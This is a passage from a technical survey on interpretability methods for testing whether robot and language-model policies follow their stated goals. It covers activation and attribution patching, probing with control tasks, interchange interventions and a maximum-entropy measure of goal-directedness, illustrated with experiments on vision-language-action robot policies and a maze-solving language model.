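The connections to the action expert matched the last row. When the requested objects differed between the two runs but were in the same place, patching any one connection, or any three adjacent ones, shifted the path by at most 2.2% of the distance to the reference. Earlier in the network, the activation for the object's word matched the first row. If the experimenters copied the activation for "banana" from a scene with the banana on the left into a run where the apple was requested and the banana was on the right, the arm could go to the banana. These networks seem to identify the requested object first and then compute its location, and the action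 expert receives mainly the location.

The finding held up when the team trained a version of MolmoBot that kept only three of the 36 connections. That version succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. After the same amount of additional training, a version that kept only connection 24, inside the important band, averaged 44.5%, while one that kept only connection 12 averaged 17.8%.

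The patching covered only the first moment of an episode, with thirteen pairs of objects in two positions. As the arm gets closer to an object, π0.5 responds much less to a change in the object's name, so the same patches might have little effect a second later.

E's formula resembles the transmission ratio, but it compares a patch's effect with the policy's own response to the new instruction, not with the movement the goal requires. For the contrary policy, the reference path leads to the wrong fruit, so a patch that sends the arm there scores 1. For the cue follower, the reference path is the same as the original, so E is undefined. A high E therefore shows where the policy responds to its goal, but not whether that response is correct.

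### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires a new run for each place in the network, which is expensive when there are thousands of places to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from the two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

AP(ℓ) = (a_ℓ^clean − a_ℓ^corrupt) · ∇M(a_ℓ^corrupt).

It asks the same question as activation patching but assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the two activations. The function min(g, 1) shows how this can go wrong in both directions, if g now stands for an activation:

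| Method | Starting at 2 and substituting 0 | Starting at 0 and substituting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (the true change) | −1 | +1 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | +2 |
| Integrated gradients between the two points | −1 | +1 |

Both errors occur in language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) finds a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between the two kinds of patching, with attribution patching making effects look about twice as large as they are. The largest outlier occurs because the output rises steeply at first and then levels off, as in the right-hand column. *AtP* (2024) covers effects that attribution patching misses, some because an attention weight is so close to its limit that the gradient is nearly zero. For these, it proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps.

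Recent work tries to predict or repair the errors. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error comes from the curvature of the output, which one extra calculation can estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components of the language model GPT-2 account for 80% of the error, so running activation patching on a few components may be enough to correct most of it. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that researchers still list the adequacy of the approximation as an open problem.

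### Five corruptions of the instruction in two VLAs

Wulff and Cangelosi applied both kinds of patching to the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, in versions trained on LIBERO's Long suite. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and corrupted the instruction in five ways. The table shows how strongly the models responded.

| Corruption | Example or method | Response |
|---|---|---|
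| Synonym | Another word with the same meaning | Weak |
| More general word | "Apple" becomes "fruit" | Weak |
| Reversed direction | "Left" becomes "right" | The strongest in the early layers of both models |
| Absent object | The noun becomes one of fifty objects that appear in no LIBERO scene | Weak, and in GR00T about the same as for a synonym |
| Empty instruction | No words at all | Strong, and in GR00T the strongest in the late layers |

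Jiang and colleagues found that inserting random nouns barely affected π0.5's success on the Long suite and modestly lowered GR00T's, which fits the weak response to absent objects. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to changes in verbs than in nouns, while the reverse was true of GR00T.

The strong response to direction words is harder to interpret. Of the five corruptions, reversing a direction is the most likely to state a different goal that the robot could achieve, such as using the right plate instead of the left. But the score M is the error in predicting the movement that the human demonstrator made under the original instruction. A policy that tracked the goal and turned toward the right plate would depart from the demonstration, and so would a policy that an odd sentence had confused, so both would show a large effect. Wulff and Cangelosi stress that their experiments establish whether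 and where language influences the action, not whether the model interprets it correctly. They suggest scoring the output against the movements that the changed instruction calls for, or letting the robot act.

The comparison of the two patching methods also limits what the table can show for π0.5. For GR00T, the estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects that activation patching measured on a subset of layers. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. The two methods disagreed most about reversed directions, where attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any corruption and activation patching found a negative one. They differed even on whether restoring the original activation moves the output closer to the demonstration or further away. Leaving out the directional cases raised the rank correlation for π0.5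 only from 0.097 to 0.251.

Both methods place the main effects in the early layers, so that part of the result is probably sound. The finer pattern for π0.5, such as which layers respond to which kind of word, needs to be confirmed with activation patching. The methods agree well on GR00T, so an experimenter who tested only that model would not have learned that they can disagree on others.

### Checking attributions by intervention

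Work on agents that play video games had already shown the need for such checks. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about these agents that were based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested claims of this kind by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks. The maps highlight a gap in the wall of bricks, and observers had concluded that the agent learns to aim for it. If so, the highlight should follow the gap when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, so it depended heavily on location.

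In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways, such as freezing it or resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score changed in nearly the same way each time. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. Measurements over 1,000 frames also showed no relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although enemies had seemed more salient when they were close. Moving the enemies didn't produce such a relationship either. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. These agents had no stated goal, but the displayed score is much like a correlated cue, and the map didn't show how the agent used it.

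Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026, *NAVBIND*) made a similar comparison for four models that follow written directions through buildings. They constructed 3,252 situations at forks in a route. In each, two instructions describe the same path up to the fork and then specify different branches, while the model's position and everything it has seen stay the same. Each situation comes with the correct next actions, up to four, for both branches. Sun and colleagues measured how often a model chose the same actions under both instructions, and how much more probable the correct actions were under the matching instruction than under the other. They also measured the overlap between the image regions that attention and gradients highlighted under the two instructions, where 1 means identical regions.

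| Model | Same actions under both instructions | Gain in probability of the correct actions | Overlap of attention maps | Overlap of gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 85.8% | 1.3% | 0.860 | 0.454 |
| StreamVLN | 32.4% | 131% | 0.602 | 0.420 |
| JanusVLN | 30.8% | 44% | 0.727 | 0.760 |
| FutureNav | 25.5% | 55% | 0.728 | 0.786 |

Uni-NaVid had the highest published success rate of the four models on a standard navigation benchmark, but the instruction hardly affected what it did at a fork. Its gradient maps still changed almost as much as StreamVLN's. Someone who saw only the gradient maps would conclude that Uni-NaVid and StreamVLN respond strongly to their instructions and that JanusVLN and FutureNav respond weakly, but the latter two changed their actions most often.

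Much of this mismatch probably arises because Sun and colleagues computed each gradient map for the actions that its own instruction calls for. One map might explain a left turn and the other a step forward, so the maps can differ even if the instruction has no influence. The attention maps avoid this problem by using the same reference actions under both instructions, and they fit the behavior better, with Uni-NaVid's changing least and StreamVLN's changing most. StreamVLN's attention maps also differed most at the step where the correct actions first diverged, unless that was the first step. But four models are too few to establish a relationship, and the maps cover regions of the image, not words of the instruction. Sun and colleagues say that a change in the maps doesn't show that the highlighted regions are relevant to the chosen branch or cause the action.

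### Influence without adherence

The contrary policy shows the exact limit of all these methods. Adding a final step that swaps the probabilities of "apple" and "banana" turns a network that implements the tracker into the contrary policy. Every computation before that step is unchanged, so the attention weights and attention shares are identical. The gradients, integrated gradients and patching effects for the probability of "apple" keep their sizes but change sign.

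The signs distinguish the two networks only if the experimenter already knows which action the goal requires. That action is obvious at the fruit table, but for a robot arm the experimenter needs successful runs of the new task, which the transmission ratio uses, or reference actions like those of Sun and colleagues. A correct sign still describes only one decision. The policy may later turn back, stall or drop the object, so measuring adherence requires running the policy.

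Activation patching between two valid goals directly measures sensitivity to a change that a user could make. Integrated gradients do the same when the baseline is another valid goal and the situation is fixed. Gradients and attribution patching only estimate this sensitivity and can miss or exaggerate it, so their results need checking on the model being studied. An attention share doesn't measure sensitivity, because it describes a single run and can be large even if every instruction would lead to the same action.

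## Probing for an internal representation of the goal

Attribution scores how much the goal input contributes to a decision. Probing tests whether an observer can recover the goal from the activations between input and output. The result is direct evidence only about whether those activations encode the goal.

### Training and scoring a probe

A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on the activations of a finished policy. The procedure has three steps:

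1. Run the policy in many situations with known goals and store the activation vector h at one chosen place, such as the instruction's tokens at layer 10.
2. Train a classifier to predict the goal from h, leaving the policy's own weights unchanged.
3. Score the classifier on activations that it did not see in training.

A linear probe gives each candidate goal g a weight vector w_g and a constant b_g, and predicts the goal with the highest score:

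ĝ = argmax_g (w_g · h + b_g).

A nonlinear probe, usually a network with one hidden layer, can combine the entries of h in more complicated ways.

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. With ten equally common goals, random guessing is right 10% of the time. But in the fruit table example, a probe can reach 95% on ordinary episodes by reading the color of the table, and that score would not show whether the activations contain the stated goal. The experimenter has to collect activations from episodes where the goal and the color vary independently, as in a goal swap. A probe that reads only the color then falls to 50%.

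### Present, easy to read and used

Three findings are easy to run together.

The goal is *present* in an activation if some probe, however complex, can recover it. This is often trivial because activations near the input contain the whole instruction, and a powerful enough probe could work out its meaning by itself.

The goal is *easy to read* if a simple probe, usually a linear one, can recover it. Later layers of the network could then extract it with a simple operation too. If a linear probe fails, the network may still store the goal in a nonlinear form.

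The policy *uses* the goal if its behavior depends on the activation that the probe reads. The probe's accuracy cannot establish this, because training and scoring a probe never involve changing anything in the network and observing how the output changes.

Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, make the point with a small network that does addition. A version with two hidden units is enough to show it. The network receives x, y and z and computes

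h₁ = x + y, h₂ = x + y + z, output = 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂.

A linear probe on h₁ recovers x + y without error, but the network doesn't use h₁ to compute its output, because the weight from h₁ to the output is zero. The probe result alone could suggest that the network first adds x and y and then adds z to the result. Overwriting h₁ tests this. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, h₁ is 3 and the output is 6. If the network added z to h₁, changing h₁ to 9 would change the output to 12, but the output stays at 6.

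### The instructed object in robots that fetch another one

Jiang and colleagues found something similar in robot policies. They probed π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which seldom switched objects on LIBERO's Object suite when the instruction named a new one. They paired each of ten scenes with six instructions, one naming each object in view, for 60 combinations. Six physical scenes with six objects each added another 36. They averaged each combination's activations over the instruction's tokens at each layer, and trained one linear probe to identify the instructed object and another to identify the scene.

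Both probes were close to 100% accurate on held-out combinations, in simulation and on the physical robots, before and after the policies were trained on these tasks. This rules out the explanation that the failures occur because the network loses track of the new name altogether.

The result for the object is less surprising than it sounds, because the probe reads the tokens that spell out the object's name. "Pick up the milk and place it in the basket" differs from the ketchup version in one word, so the averaged activations will differ as long as the layer keeps some trace of that word. Each of the ten objects also appears in six of the simulated scenes, so a held-out combination usually pairs a sentence from the training set with a different background, and the probe can succeed by recognizing the sentence.

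The scene probe is more informative. When the same instruction occurs in six scenes, a probe that has only its text can identify the right scene at best a sixth of the time, so an accuracy near 100% means that the instruction's tokens carry much information from the camera images.

To learn why the robot goes to the old object, the experimenter would run the same 60 combinations and train the probe on the action tokens, which contain no words and belong to the part of the network that generates movements. If the probe could not decode the new object's name there, the information would have been lost on the way from the language part. If it could, the action-generating part would have the information but give it little weight. A fix for one of these faults might not fix the other.

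*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports two measurements that give partial evidence. Its goal probes on π0.5 reached 76.4% in the part that processes images and text and 62.6% in the action expert, so the goal is somewhat harder to read where the movement is computed, though the gap is modest. Its probes for the type of prompt exceeded 99% but are weaker evidence about goals. The prompt types included an empty string, a negated instruction and a remark such as "Move slowly", and a classifier could tell these apart without detecting which object the robot should fetch.

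Jiang and colleagues also applied each network's final output step to the action tokens at earlier layers to get a provisional movement from each one. They measured how far this movement shifted when the instruction changed. Names of absent objects shifted it least, names of other visible objects more, and random sentences most. So the new name does affect the movement computation. But the measure is a squared distance, so it can't show whether the shift points toward the new object, and the results come from one successful run per model.

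### From target to scene after fine-tuning

A probe can succeed even when the information it detects accounts for little of the variation in a model's activations. Jiang and colleagues therefore also asked how much of the variation in the instruction's activations comes from the named object and how much from the scene. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning on the tasks.

Their method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, describes every activation vector as a sum of twelve shared patterns, each with a strength of zero or more. Because the patterns are the same for both versions of the model, a pattern's strengths before and after fine-tuning are comparable. For each pattern, they predicted the strengths from the scene, from the named object, and from both together, and recorded the share of variance that each prediction explained (R²). The unique contributions are

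U_scene = R²_both − R²_object and U_object = R²_both − R²_scene.

Suppose the object alone explains 70% of a pattern's variance, the scene alone 20%, and both together 90%. The object's unique contribution is then 90 − 20 = 70 points, and the scene's is 90 − 70 = 20. The subtraction matters because each simulated scene contains only six of the ten objects, so knowing the scene narrows down the object.

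After fine-tuning, the scene's unique contribution rose and the object's fell for all twelve patterns, at every analyzed layer from the second onward. Patterns that had mostly followed the named object came to follow the scene. Jiang and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of π0.5's activations shows a related change. Before fine-tuning, points cluster by named object at every plotted layer. Afterward they still do so at the first layer, but at the middle layers they cluster by scene.

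A linear probe can decode the goal object almost perfectly even when the object accounts for little of the variance in the activations. Suppose one entry of an activation vector equals the scene's number plus a hundredth of the object's number, and another entry equals the scene's number alone. The object accounts for about 0.01% of the variance in the first entry, but a linear probe can recover the object's number exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first and multiplying by 100.

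Jiang and colleagues describe the growing weight of the scene as consistent with the robots' preference for the old object, but write that it establishes no causal link between the two. Training on ten scenes could lead any policy to distinguish them, including one that follows its instructions. Repeating the analysis on a policy whose training paired each scene with several instructions would show whether the shift is specific to policies that ignore their instructions.

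### A map and a plan in a grid-world agent

Probing tokens that don't mention the goal prevents the probe from reading the goal off its own name. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) probes GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The prompt shows a maze as a grid of symbols, one token per cell, with letters for the model's position and the goal. The model is asked to take the shortest route, one move at a time, and it writes out some reasoning before each move.

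Arghal and colleagues stored activations at the last three tokens before the reasoning starts and the last three before the answer. These are formatting tokens that are the same in every prompt, so any information about a particular maze in their activations must have come from other tokens.

The map probe takes such an activation and the coordinates of one cell, and predicts whether that cell holds the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or nothing (in mazes smaller than the maximum 15 × 15). Applying it to every cell gives a decoded map. A nonlinear probe classified about 70% of cells correctly overall. On 11 × 11 mazes it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Random guessing among the five types would give 20%. The activations therefore contain information about the layout, but it is not easy to decode.

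In the decoded maps, the probe marked the goal's cell in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on maze size, but it also marked neighboring cells as the goal. When Arghal and colleagues kept only the most probable cell, it was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest mazes. Always guessing the middle of such a maze would be off by about 6.5 steps if goals were spread evenly, so the probe does recover the goal's rough location.

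A second kind of probe predicts the model's next ten moves at once, and its score is the share of cases where the first N predictions are all correct. The table compares the probes' results before and after the reasoning.

| What the probe decodes | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of each cell, accuracy | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| Distance to the goal, variance explained | 40% | 36% | 0% |
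| Next move, accuracy | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |

The map was harder to decode from activations after the reasoning than from those before it, while the next move was easier to decode. Activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of five or more moves, with 7.3% of five-move sequences fully correct. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift in emphasis from the layout and the longer route to the immediate action.

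The strength of the evidence for a long plan depends on the baseline. Arghal and colleagues compare against 0.25 to the power N, which is 0.1% for five moves. But routes through a maze often continue in a straight line. If a move repeats the one before it 70% of the time, a probe with no access to the activations could always predict five moves in the same direction and be right 0.25 × 0.7⁴ = 6% of the time. A probe trained on the routes alone would be a fairer comparison. The accuracy for the next move doesn't have this problem, and if anything it is low. By the end of its reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, so the activations should almost fully determine the choice, yet the probe misses it a third of the time. A probe's score is only a lower bound on the information in the activations.

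Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded maps to judge the model's mistakes. An agent that misjudges where the goal is may take a wrong turn while still heading for where it represents the goal to be. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true maze were right in the decoded one. This suggests that many errors come from a poor map, though a success rate would count them as failures to pursue the goal. However, the true maze predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did, so some of the inaccuracy in the decoded maps probably comes from the probe. A comparison with maps displaced at random would show how many wrong moves look right by chance.

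### Control tasks and removal

One safeguard tests whether the probe does the work itself. In a control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, the experimenter gives each word an arbitrary label, chosen at random once and then kept. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference

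selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scored 97% on the real task and 95% on the control would have a selectivity of 2 points, so its 97% would be weak evidence about how the network organizes information.

Jiang and colleagues describe no control task for their probes. Such a task could give each of the ten objects a random label of "red" or "blue". A linear probe that can tell ten sentences apart could very probably learn these labels too, so its selectivity would be near zero. The probe therefore can't distinguish a network that represents the goal from one that only keeps ten sentences distinct. Arghal and colleagues varied the size of the probe instead. The largest of their three plan probes was not consistently the best, which counts against the idea that the probe solves the maze on its own.

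Control tasks address whether the goal is easy to read. Testing whether it is used requires intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) remove the property that a probe has found. They train a linear probe with weight vector w and subtract from each activation its component along w:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.

"Amnesic Probing" tests whether a network uses a property by removing it from the network's activations. The method trains a linear probe to predict the property, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. The network then computes its output from the reduced activations. If the output changes more than it does after removing the same number of random directions, the network was using the property. The paper found that how accurately a probe recovers a property need not track how much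 the network's performance depends on it.

Information about the goal has to be removed completely, since a leftover trace could keep the behavior intact, and selectively, since removing unrelated information could disrupt the behavior for other reasons.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how far a probe's directions can lie from those that matter. Their subject is truth, not goals. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions wrongly and trained a probe that distinguished true from false statements almost perfectly. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, split the probe's direction into parts called features. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice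 between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both lists. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed:

| What they removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's own reading |
|---|---|---|
| Features in both top lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest effect by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
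| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Of these sets, the one that moved the probe's reading most changed only half as many answers as the features in both lists. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something the model uses, but most answers stayed the same. These results come from one model and one layer, and intervening on a robot's goal may have different effects.

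Removing the goal representation, like giving an empty instruction, can't show whether a different goal would have sent the robot elsewhere. Testing that requires substituting one goal for another.

### Substituting the goal representation

The test that would count replaces the internal representation of one goal with that of another and observes whether the behavior moves to the substituted goal. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of exchange an interchange intervention. For a robot it could run as follows:

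1. Run the policy with the instruction "milk" and store the activation at the place where the probe reads the goal.
2. In a scene where the milk and the ketchup have changed places, run the policy with "ketchup" and insert the stored activation at the same place.
3. Score the run as a goal swap, by recording whether the robot goes for the milk, the ketchup or neither.
4. Repeat with a random vector of the same size, and with an activation from another "ketchup" run.

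As in the patching experiments on VLAs, the changed layout shows whether the stored activation represents the milk or only its location. The size of the effect should also be compared with the effect of naming a different goal in the instruction. If a policy rarely switches to a newly named object, inserting that name's activation is unlikely to work better, so a failure would not show that the probe read from the wrong place.

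In 7 × 7 mazes, Arghal and colleagues moved the goal or the agent so that the correct move changed, then copied activations between the two versions. Copying at any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying at all layers did, but only at the tokens that depict the maze or at the token just before the answer. Neither of these changes shows that the model uses the map that the probes decoded before the reasoning, because replacing every activation at the maze tokens amounts to showing the model another maze, and the last token already carries the decision. The model can look back at the maze while it reasons, which probably explains why it doesn't need the map at the formatting tokens. Redundancy is another possible reason. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)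 note that such models can hold the same information in many components at once.

Grant and colleagues made far larger substitutions in robot policies. They recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert at two late layers during one task and inserted them, step by step, into a run with a different scene and instruction. Across 1,968 such runs, the robot's movements resembled the recorded task more than the requested one in 99.6% of comparisons, excluding near ties. The robot completed the requested task in 2.6% of runs. Inserting random vectors of the same size had no such effect. On a physical arm running π0.5, they swapped activations between a task with a plush toy and one with toy blocks. The arm carried out the recorded task in all 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and never without the insertion.

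The policy's behavior depends on these activations, but they represent a movement toward fixed coordinates rather than the goal. When the experimenters moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm and inserted the activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 runs and closed its gripper on empty air or on whichever block was there. Without the insertion, the policy went to the object's new position. This agrees with the patching results, in which the action expert received mainly a location.

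The evidence for a goal representation comes from the part of the policy that processes images and text. Grant and colleagues left the instruction empty and edited the activations at the positions it would have occupied. In four of five architectures, the edit made the policy choose the right task again, while random edits and edits taken from a wrong task did not. The edit had no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert.

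This comes close to the test, but restoring a missing goal is easier than overriding a stated one. The wrong-task edits would be stronger evidence if the robot then carried out the wrong task, rather than just failing at the original. Grant and colleagues also report that, in every model with separate pathways, inserting activations from a run with one instruction into a run with another steered the robot toward the first instruction's target. Because the scene was the same in both runs, a copied movement could produce the same outcome. In SmolVLA, a smaller policy, insertions between tasks sent the arm to wrong locations when made in the action expert, and mostly made it stall until time ran out when made in the language-and-vision part.

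A milder intervention adds to the activation a multiple of the direction that separates two goals:

h̃ = h + α v, where v is the average activation under g′ minus the average under g.

Barez and colleagues describe such steering as a causal test for probes, since a probe's weight vector can serve as v. Raising α could show whether a policy that ignores "milk" in the ketchup scene would fetch the milk if the signal were stronger. They also warn that a direction found on one task or model may fail on another, and that a large α can change behavior through pathways the network doesn't normally use. Success at high α would show that the policy can act on the goal, but its dependence on the goal in ordinary operation must be measured at α = 0.

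## Telling the stated goal from rival explanations

When a person asks a robot at the green table for the apple and the robot takes it, the robot may be fetching the named fruit or the fruit that matches the table's color. Both explanations fit this behavior equally well. An experimenter can compare explanations by how well each one predicts what the policy does.

Each explanation gives a probability for every action in every situation. Over a set of episodes, the evidence for the stated goal over the cue is

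L = Σ_i log₂ [P(a_i | goal explanation) / P(a_i | cue explanation)].

A positive L favors the stated goal and a negative L favors the cue. Suppose that under both explanations, the gripper takes the wrong fruit by accident 5% of the time. When the color and the goal agree, both explanations predict the same fruit with 95% probability, so the episode adds log₂ 1 = 0 bits to L. When the color and the goal conflict, the observed action has a probability of 95% under one explanation and 5% under the other, so the episode raises or lowers L by log₂ 19, about 4.2 bits. Only the conflicting episodes provide evidence, as with success rates.

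### The crossed design

A crossed design pairs every goal with every value of the cue equally often. In the fruit table example, the goal is "apple" or "banana" and the table is green or white, so each of the four combinations appears in the same number of episodes. The effect of the goal is the policy's average chance of taking the apple when the goal is "apple" minus its average chance when the goal is "banana". The effect of the color is the average chance of taking the apple on green tables minus the average on white ones.

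| Table and stated goal | Tracker | Cue follower | Mixed | Contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, "apple" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Green, "banana" | 0% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| White, "apple" | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| White, "banana" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Effect of the goal | +100 | 0 | +20 | −100 |
| Effect of the color | 0 | +100 | +80 | 0 |

A hundred episodes contain about five conflicts at the training frequencies and fifty when crossed. Five conflicts are enough to tell the tracker from the cue follower, but the mixed policy has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of matching the cue follower in all five. With fifty conflicts, that chance falls to about one in 70,000.

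Swapping the goal at both tables and keeping the runs under the original goals produces the same four cells as a crossed design. The crossed design also measures the cue's effect separately, so the experimenter can tell whether the cue drives the behavior when the goal doesn't.

Two policies can have the same goal and color effects but behave differently. Suppose one policy follows its goal on green tables and always takes the banana on white ones, while another flips a coin in each episode to decide whether to follow the goal or match the table. Both policies have goal and color effects of 50 points each. Only the four separate cells show that the first policy reliably follows its goal on green tables and ignores it on white ones.

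### Changing the image under a fixed instruction

A goal swap changes the instruction and keeps the scene, but Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *LA4VLA*. They trained a vision-language-action model in the usual way on short movements, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. They then changed only the image, keeping the instruction and the reading of the robot's joints and gripper fixed. The replacement was a blank image, an image of the same scene that did not match the instruction, or an image from a recording of the opposite movement.

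Each case produces a predicted displacement p, the vector from the start of the movement to its end. Lin and colleagues computed four scores from these vectors:

- The directional alignment rate (DAR) is the share of cases in which p points to the instructed side, so that p · u > 0, where u is the instructed direction. Choosing at random gives 0.5.
- The direction consistency score (DCS) is the average cosine of the angle between p and the demonstrated movement. It runs from −1 to 1.
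- The separability ratio (SR) divides the average distance between displacements under different instructions by the average distance under the same instruction. A value near 1 means that the instruction makes no visible difference.
- The silhouette score (SS) checks whether each displacement lies closer to others with the same instruction than to those with another. It also runs from −1 to 1.

The table gives averages over 100 cases per condition.

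| Image | DAR | DCS | SR | SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that belongs to the instruction | 0.98 | 0.95 | 2.35 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.63 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| Same scene, wrong moment or movement | 0.66 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| From the opposite movement | 0.35 | 0.03 | 1.03 | −0.04 |

With the matching image, the policy seemed to follow its instructions almost perfectly, moving to the instructed side in 98% of cases. With the opposite image, it did so in 35% of cases. Random choices would give between 40% and 60% in most samples of this size, so the image pulled the movement away from the instruction. The image did not fully determine the movement, because a policy that followed only the image would have moved to the instructed side in about 2% of cases.

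SR and SS measure sensitivity, so the contrary policy would score as well on them as the tracker. They are also hard to interpret in the last row, where the image always contradicts the instruction. A policy that followed only the image would move down when the instruction was "up" and up when it was "down", so its movements would separate perfectly by instruction. The observed ratio of 1.03 suggests that the tested policy followed neither input consistently. Separating the influence of the image from that of the instruction requires pooling the matching and opposite images, as a crossed design does.

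Two features of the test make the results less clear than Lin and colleagues suggest. The policy received an image from one recording and a joint reading from another, so the two probably disagreed about the arm's position, which never happens in training. Some instructions also refer to the scene, as in "move upward to approach the target". If the new image shows the target below the gripper, the instruction contradicts itself, and even a policy that tracks instructions perfectly has no clearly correct action. Some of the drop may come from confusing inputs, as it did when other teams gave robots random sentences.

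Their experiments on a physical robot avoid this by using the same starting scene for every goal within a task, so the scene gives no information about the goal. The robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or put a drink in one cell of a grid. Their best policy, which was first trained on movements paired with instructions but no images, succeeded in 83.3% of trials, 45 points more than a baseline without that training. A policy that carried out one fixed choice per task could average about 28%. The baseline's 38.3% is not far above that, so it may have mostly ignored the instruction, though clumsy movement could also explain its low score. The button task also counts a trial as a success if the robot presses the right button at least once before time runs out, so a robot that pressed all four in turn would pass. Keeping the scene constant rules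 it out as an explanation, but measuring how strongly a cue in the scene affects the policy requires varying that cue.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the comparison of explanations into a score. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior. The calculation has three steps:

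1. Write the candidate goal as a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome.
2. For every average utility that some policy could reach, find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a family of predictions that runs from clumsy to perfect pursuit of the goal.
3. Find the member of the family that best predicts the actual policy, and measure how much better it does than a uniform guess.

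For a single decision, the family has a simple form,

π_β(a|s) = exp(β E[U|a,s]) / Σ_a′ exp(β E[U|a′,s]),

where β sets how reliably the policy picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it always takes the best action. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is then

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions. For longer tasks, the logarithms add up over all decisions. Maximizing over β means that doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and that a clumsy policy can still count as pursuing the goal.

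MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes toward cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction also gives an 80% chance of going toward the cheese, and the score is 0.19 using natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit.

At the fruit table, one utility function can reward taking the named fruit and the other can reward taking the fruit that matches the table. If, in a fraction p of episodes, the policy takes the fruit that a function rewards, its score for that function is 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) is again the entropy of an event with probability p.

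| Policy | Training frequencies: named fruit | Training frequencies: matching fruit | Crossed: named fruit | Crossed: matching fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Cue follower | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Contrary | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |

At the training frequencies, the cue follower scores 0.71 for a goal it never uses, so a high score for the stated goal means little without the rival's score. The difference between the two scores is the average evidence per episode for the stated goal over its rival. For the tracker, this difference is 0.29 bits at the training frequencies and 1 bit in the crossed set.

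The contrary policy ties with the tracker again, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, arguing that consistently avoiding an outcome is no more likely to be an accident than consistently reaching it. They also suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random, which would give the contrary policy a score of −1 for the named fruit.

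The utility function also has to depend on the instruction. If it depended only on which fruit the robot takes, the tracker would score zero in the crossed set, because it takes each fruit half the time. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about goal-conditioned agents in general.

A rival goal can score higher than the true goal even when the policy is optimal for the true goal. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues trained optimal policies for goal regions of one to four squares. As the region grew, the score for the true goal fell, because more policies reach a large region by luck. They then searched for the utility function that best explained each policy, and the score for that function stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest squares of the region, so "reach the nearest squares" predicted their movements better than the reward they were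 optimal for. An experimenter who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the policies had learned a narrower goal.

The method also takes a lot of compute because it requires running many policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues have tested it only in that small grid.

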